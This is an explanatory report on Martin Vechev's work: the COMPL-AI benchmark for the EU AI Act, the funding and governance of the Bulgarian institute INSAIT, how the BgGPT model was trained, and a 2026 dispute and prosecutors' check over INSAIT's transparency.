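European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed COMPL-AI at its launch as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements". His comment did not amount to accepting COMPL-AI's scores as evidence of compliance.

Guldimann and colleagues wrote that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding. They added that they could not draw firm conclusions from its scores about whether a model complies until official standards exist. For example, a disclosure score of 0.73 means little legally if no one has decided what score is enough.

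Yet they also concluded that none of the twelve models fully complied with the Act. The two statements are compatible because the second rests largely on things that were missing, which can be identified without an agreed pass mark. No model had a watermark, and developers published too little about their training data and methods. Most of the Act's obligations had not yet begun to apply, so the conclusion was about readiness for the law. The rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

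Guldimann and colleagues hoped that their work would help with the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those rules, which appeared in 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* points out that, by the Code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A good score on COMPL-AI, an unofficial test suite, must be weaker evidence. COMPL-AI is more useful for finding problems. If it shows that a company's chatbot often claims to be human, the company should fix that, however a court would interpret the score.

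At the launch, Vechev invited researchers, developers and regulators to improve the tool's mapping from law to tests and to add benchmarks. He said the same method could work for future laws in other jurisdictions, but did not say whether he considered the Act too strict or too lenient. The paper he co-wrote is more openly favorable, describing the Act as "a significant step towards responsible AI development" and predicting that it will push companies to build safer and fairer models. His ETH Zurich page calls the problem LatticeFlow addresses, making AI models robust, reliable and safe, "a pressing societal problem".

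## Founding and running INSAIT, and the dispute over its oversight

INSAIT, which built COMPL-AI with ETH Zurich and LatticeFlow, is a public institution, and the Bulgarian state pays for much of it. Vechev presented the idea for the institute in April 2019, in a talk on competing in an AI economy at an event organized by Bulgaria's education minister. The government of Boyko Borissov, who leads the party GERB, established INSAIT by decree on 18 February 2021. Parliament ratified the agreement with ETH Zurich and EPFL, ETH Zurich's sister university in Lausanne, on 8 September that year, after Borissov had left office.

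The institute opened on 11 April 2022, under another new government. INSAIT's program for the day lists Vechev as "Architect of INSAIT". The listed speakers include Prime Minister Kiril Petkov, Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, Nobel laureate Dan Shechtman and the presidents of both Swiss universities. Rumen Radev, then President of Bulgaria, is also listed; he was prime minister by the time of the dispute in 2026.

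### Money and governance

INSAIT is a special unit of Sofia University with its own regulations, which the university's academic council approved. The state committed about 166 million leva (85.1 million euros) for 2021 to 2030. Companies have also donated money, including $1.5 million from VMware and $1 million each from Amazon and Google. Since 2023 a separate foundation has also supported the institute.

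A supervisory board governs INSAIT. Vechev chairs it and is also the institute's scientific director. Borislav Petrov, the executive director, manages the institute. The board's other listed members are Srdjan Capkun of ETH Zurich, James Larus of EPFL and Eran Yahav of the Technion, Vechev's co-author from his IBM years. Andreas Krause, who worked with Vechev on JSNice and co-founded LatticeFlow, sits on a separate advisory board.

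A board like this can judge research, and it keeps party politics out of appointments, which is useful in a country that has changed governments so often. But Vechev chairs the body that supervises his own work as scientific director, alongside people he has known for years, and the state had no seat on it before the dispute. This makes it reasonable to ask about outside oversight, though it is not evidence of misconduct.

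Part of the money goes to students. Undergraduates in INSAIT's EXPLORER program at Sofia University receive 36,000 euros over their degree, according to the newspaper Sega's report on the dispute, *Прокуратурата се самосезира за непрозрачност на института ИНСАИТ към СУ* (2026). INSAIT also runs a summer research program for undergraduates from around the world and doctoral programs of up to five years.

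### Creating technology, and what it costs

In 2023 Vechev argued that the region has to create technology, not just apply it. A Sofia company that builds a customer service system on an American model can make good money, but the model's developer sets the price, decides how well it handles Bulgarian and can withdraw it. By December 2026 he was describing a more practical ambition, for Bulgaria to become one of the few countries using AI at a world-class level in the key sectors of the state.

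The cost of creating a leading model became a subject of public debate in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that had reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Vechev argued that this number was misleading. DeepSeek had calculated a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That covers a single training run of about two months on 2,048 chips. It leaves out the earlier research and the many experiments a developer usually needs before a successful run. It also leaves out the cost of buying the chips, which would be about $61 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

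For Bulgarian, INSAIT started from models that others had already trained and released, which was cheaper than building one from scratch. A government that mistook $6 million for the full price of a leading model might conclude that it could build one from scratch.

### BgGPT

INSAIT presents BgGPT as the first open language model made specifically for Bulgarian. One version is based on Gemma 2, a family of models that Google released for anyone to download. INSAIT trained the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, on about 100 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words), 85 billion of them Bulgarian and 15 billion English. This added about 5% to the roughly 2 trillion tokens Google had used to train the original.

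The main danger in this kind of training is that the model forgets what it knew. Every adjustment that improves its Bulgarian also changes weights that it uses for English, arithmetic or general knowledge. Keeping some English in the mix helps. INSAIT also used a method named Branch-and-Merge, which Vechev, Raychev and colleagues presented in 2024:

1. Divide the new text into slices.
2. Make two copies of the model and train each on a different slice.
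3. Merge the copies into one model by combining their weights.
4. Start again from the merged model with the next two slices.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.60 in one copy and 0.62 in the other. A plain average gives 0.61, so the merged model keeps nearly all of the change. If another weight moves from 0.50 to 0.60 in one copy and to 0.40 in the other, the average is 0.50 and the change disappears. Merging therefore tends to keep the changes that come from both slices and drop those that come from only one, which leaves more of the original model intact. The researchers reported less forgetting than with ordinary continued training, with little or no loss of performance in the new language.

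INSAIT then trained the model to follow instructions, using Bulgarian examples derived from real conversations. INSAIT and ETH Zurich made a Ukrainian model, MamayLM, in a similar way, by training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 75 billion tokens of Ukrainian and English text. BgGPT 3.0, which INSAIT announced in March 2026, also handles images and speech. It is meant to be free for the public and to serve government and industry.

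INSAIT says BgGPT has been downloaded more than 450,000 times. Mediapool.bg's *Колко струва INSAIT и какво получава България* (2026) published the figure as part of the institute's reply to its critics. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one developer may download several versions to try them out, and a ministry could serve thousands of people from a single copy.

### Research rankings and BRAIN++

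In March 2026 INSAIT ranked 14th in Europe and first in Eastern Europe on CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science institutions by their papers at leading conferences and divides the credit for each paper among its authors. It ranked sixth in Europe for computer vision. The 14th place is a strong result for an institute that published its first papers in 2023, but it depends on the site's settings. It counts only papers from 2023 on, which excludes older universities' earlier work, and only those in computer vision, robotics, machine learning, language processing and algorithms. The comparison leaves out security and cryptography, which INSAIT also lists among its research areas.

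The largest project is BRAIN++, a 90-million-euro "AI factory" that INSAIT is developing with Sofia Tech Park. Bulgaria won a place in the European Union's AI factory program in March 2025. The money is for a data center in Sofia with a new supercomputer, Discoverer++, along with cloud access, training and support for startups, smaller companies and researchers. INSAIT's part is to develop models for robotics, satellite observation of the Earth, and language. BRAIN++ is worth slightly more than the state's ten-year commitment to INSAIT, but much of that is for computing equipment that will serve the whole country and is not income for the institute.

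### The complaint and the prosecutors' check

In 2023, the nationalist party Revival asked the education minister, Galin Tsokov, about INSAIT's results, and he replied that the state's investment was beginning to pay off. The dispute of 2026 began in the software industry. On 28 November, Dobroslav Dimitrov of BRAIT, an employers' association for technology companies, gave an interview that Mediapool.bg published as *Скъпият мит INSAIT* (2026). The headline calls INSAIT an expensive myth that takes millions from the budget without accountability and has no effect on Bulgarian business.

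Two days later the Sofia City Prosecutor's Office opened a check on its own initiative, citing the press coverage. Vesti.bg's *Прокуратурата започва проверка на института INSAIT* reports that the supervising prosecutor assigned the check to the national police, who have two months to report. The deadline is therefore about the end of January 2027. Opening a check does not establish wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no findings by 6 December.

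The prosecutors' statement repeats Dimitrov's allegations that it was unclear what INSAIT develops, that only 8 of its 39 doctoral students were Bulgarian, and that companies based on its work register in Switzerland and Britain, with no share for the Bulgarian state. It also repeats a claim that most members of the institute's management board also run its private foundation, and a question about national security.

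Vechev answered on 30 November that INSAIT is a public institute and that every euro it spends is subject to financial control, according to Mediapool.bg's *NSAIT* (2026). He and Borislav Petrov replied more fully on television, in remarks that Fakti.bg's *INSAIT отхвърли критиките за непрозрачност* summarized on 6 December. They said that INSAIT sends its accounts every year to Sofia University, the education ministry and the Swiss partners. Petrov called the criticism a "multilayered attack" containing false facts and disinformation.

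The two sides are partly talking about different things, since an institute can report every expense to its ministry without letting taxpayers or rival software companies see where the money went. If Vechev and Petrov are right about the yearly accounts, "without accountability" is an exaggeration. But Dimitrov had a point about public access, because INSAIT agreed to publish the accounts only after the dispute began.

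### How much money?

Much of the confusion comes from figures that measure different things, some in leva and some in euros:

| Figure | In euros | What it refers to | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 million leva | 85.9 million | State money over ten years | Dimitrov |
| 85.1 million euros | 85.1 million | State commitment, 2021–2030 | Education minister |
| 28.56 million euros | 28.56 million | State money provided, 2021–2025 | Education minister and INSAIT |
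| 15 million leva | 7.7 million | State money spent in the first five years | Borislav Petrov |
| About 15 million euros | 15 million | State money spent | Vechev |
| Over 65 million euros | 65 million | Investments and donations attracted | Vechev |

Dimitrov's figure is close to the state's full commitment, but by the end of 2025 the state had provided only about a third of that amount. The news site News.bg wrote that nobody knew what INSAIT had spent the 168 million leva on, although the institute had not yet received most of the money. To meet the full commitment by 2030, the state would have to pay 56.5 million euros over five years, about twice as much per year as before.

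On the same program, Vechev and Petrov gave spending figures that differ by a factor of almost two, which did not help their case. Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro in January 2026, so one of them may have named the wrong currency, but according to Fakti.bg no one explained the difference during the conversation. Even by Vechev's higher figure, INSAIT had apparently not spent 13.6 million euros, nearly half of what the state provided. There may be an ordinary reason, such as saving for equipment or future hiring, and the accounts should show it.

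Vechev described the 65 million euros as investments and donations attracted for Bulgaria, which is broader than money received by INSAIT. He compared this figure with what the institute had spent, a ratio of about four to one. Compared with what the state had provided, the ratio is 2.3 to one. The gifts from VMware, Amazon and Google come to $3.5 million, so most of the total must have come from elsewhere. INSAIT also wrote on 5 December that it had helped attract 45 million euros of European money for Bulgarian business, and the two figures may overlap. In the same reply, it disputed a study by the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences that it said critics were using to discredit Bulgarian AI.

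### Students, companies and security

The small number of Bulgarian doctoral students is weak evidence of failure. INSAIT's purpose includes bringing foreign researchers to Sofia, and having 31 foreign students out of 39 suggests that it can. Dimitrov's stronger argument is that the foreign students take generous stipends from the Bulgarian state, put INSAIT's name on their papers and then leave. It is too early to judge whether they leave, because INSAIT opened in April 2022 and its doctorates take up to five years, so it will have had few graduates by the end of 2026.

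Vechev and Petrov denied that anyone uses INSAIT's research to set up businesses. Yet Martian Lawyers Club, a games company that raised $2.2 million in 2023, is known as INSAIT's first spin-off, and LogicStar, which Vechev co-founded, is known as a joint spin-out of INSAIT and ETH Zurich. The denial could still be accurate if the founders took only their general knowledge and not software or inventions that belong to the institute. Financial accounts may not settle this, and checking it would require the documents that determine who owns the research and on what terms a company may use it.

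Prosecutors relayed an allegation that INSAIT's work with the defense ministry, the tax agency, the National Audit Office and several municipalities may pose a security risk. The allegation does not mention a leak or any other incident. The link with the audit office is also a little awkward because that office audits public spending and might one day have to examine INSAIT's.

### The government's response

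The cabinet responded by drawing closer to the institute. Three ministers held a briefing on 2 December, with Vechev present (Panayotova, 2026, *Държавата ще има свой представител в надзорния съвет на INSAIT*, News.bg). The state will appoint a representative to the supervisory board, and INSAIT will publish its accounts going back to its foundation. The economy minister, Alexander Pulev, said that INSAIT's leaders had promised to cooperate fully with the investigators. A day later, the minister for digital transformation, Ivan Vasilev, announced that the institute would join a national program for AI in the state administration, according to Cross.bg's *Министър Василев* (2026).

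Vechev said he would welcome a state representative if the government saw a need for one. If the state adds one member to the four now listed, it will hear the board's discussions but will not control the board. That may be a sensible balance for a research institute. But the government also wants INSAIT's services, so its representative will be supervising an organization that the cabinet's own plans depend on.

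The politicians agreed that INSAIT deserved protection but disagreed about who was attacking it. On 2 December Borissov called it the "cherry on the cake" of the technology sector and blamed the attacks on envy of its professors. Yanev (2026), in *След интервюто в News.bg*, quotes him as saying that he had created the institute and that Radev, who had opened it, should now call off his henchmen. Krasimir Valchev, a GERB member of parliament who was education minister when Vechev made his proposal in 2019, said that Bulgaria lacked the scientific base to build such an institute alone. He urged the software industry to show humility and suspected that personal feelings were involved.

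Radev, who had met Vechev and Borislav Petrov in June to discuss a wider partnership, replied the next morning that the attackers were GERB activists trying to wreck his efforts to modernize the economy. Panayotova (2026), in *Румен Радев*, also reports his complaint that prosecutors who sleep through hundreds of articles about corruption had woken up at the same time as these attacks. Borissov's and Radev's explanations cannot both be right, and neither accounts for Revival's questions in 2023. Vechev said that INSAIT had no way of knowing who was behind the attack or whether it was political.
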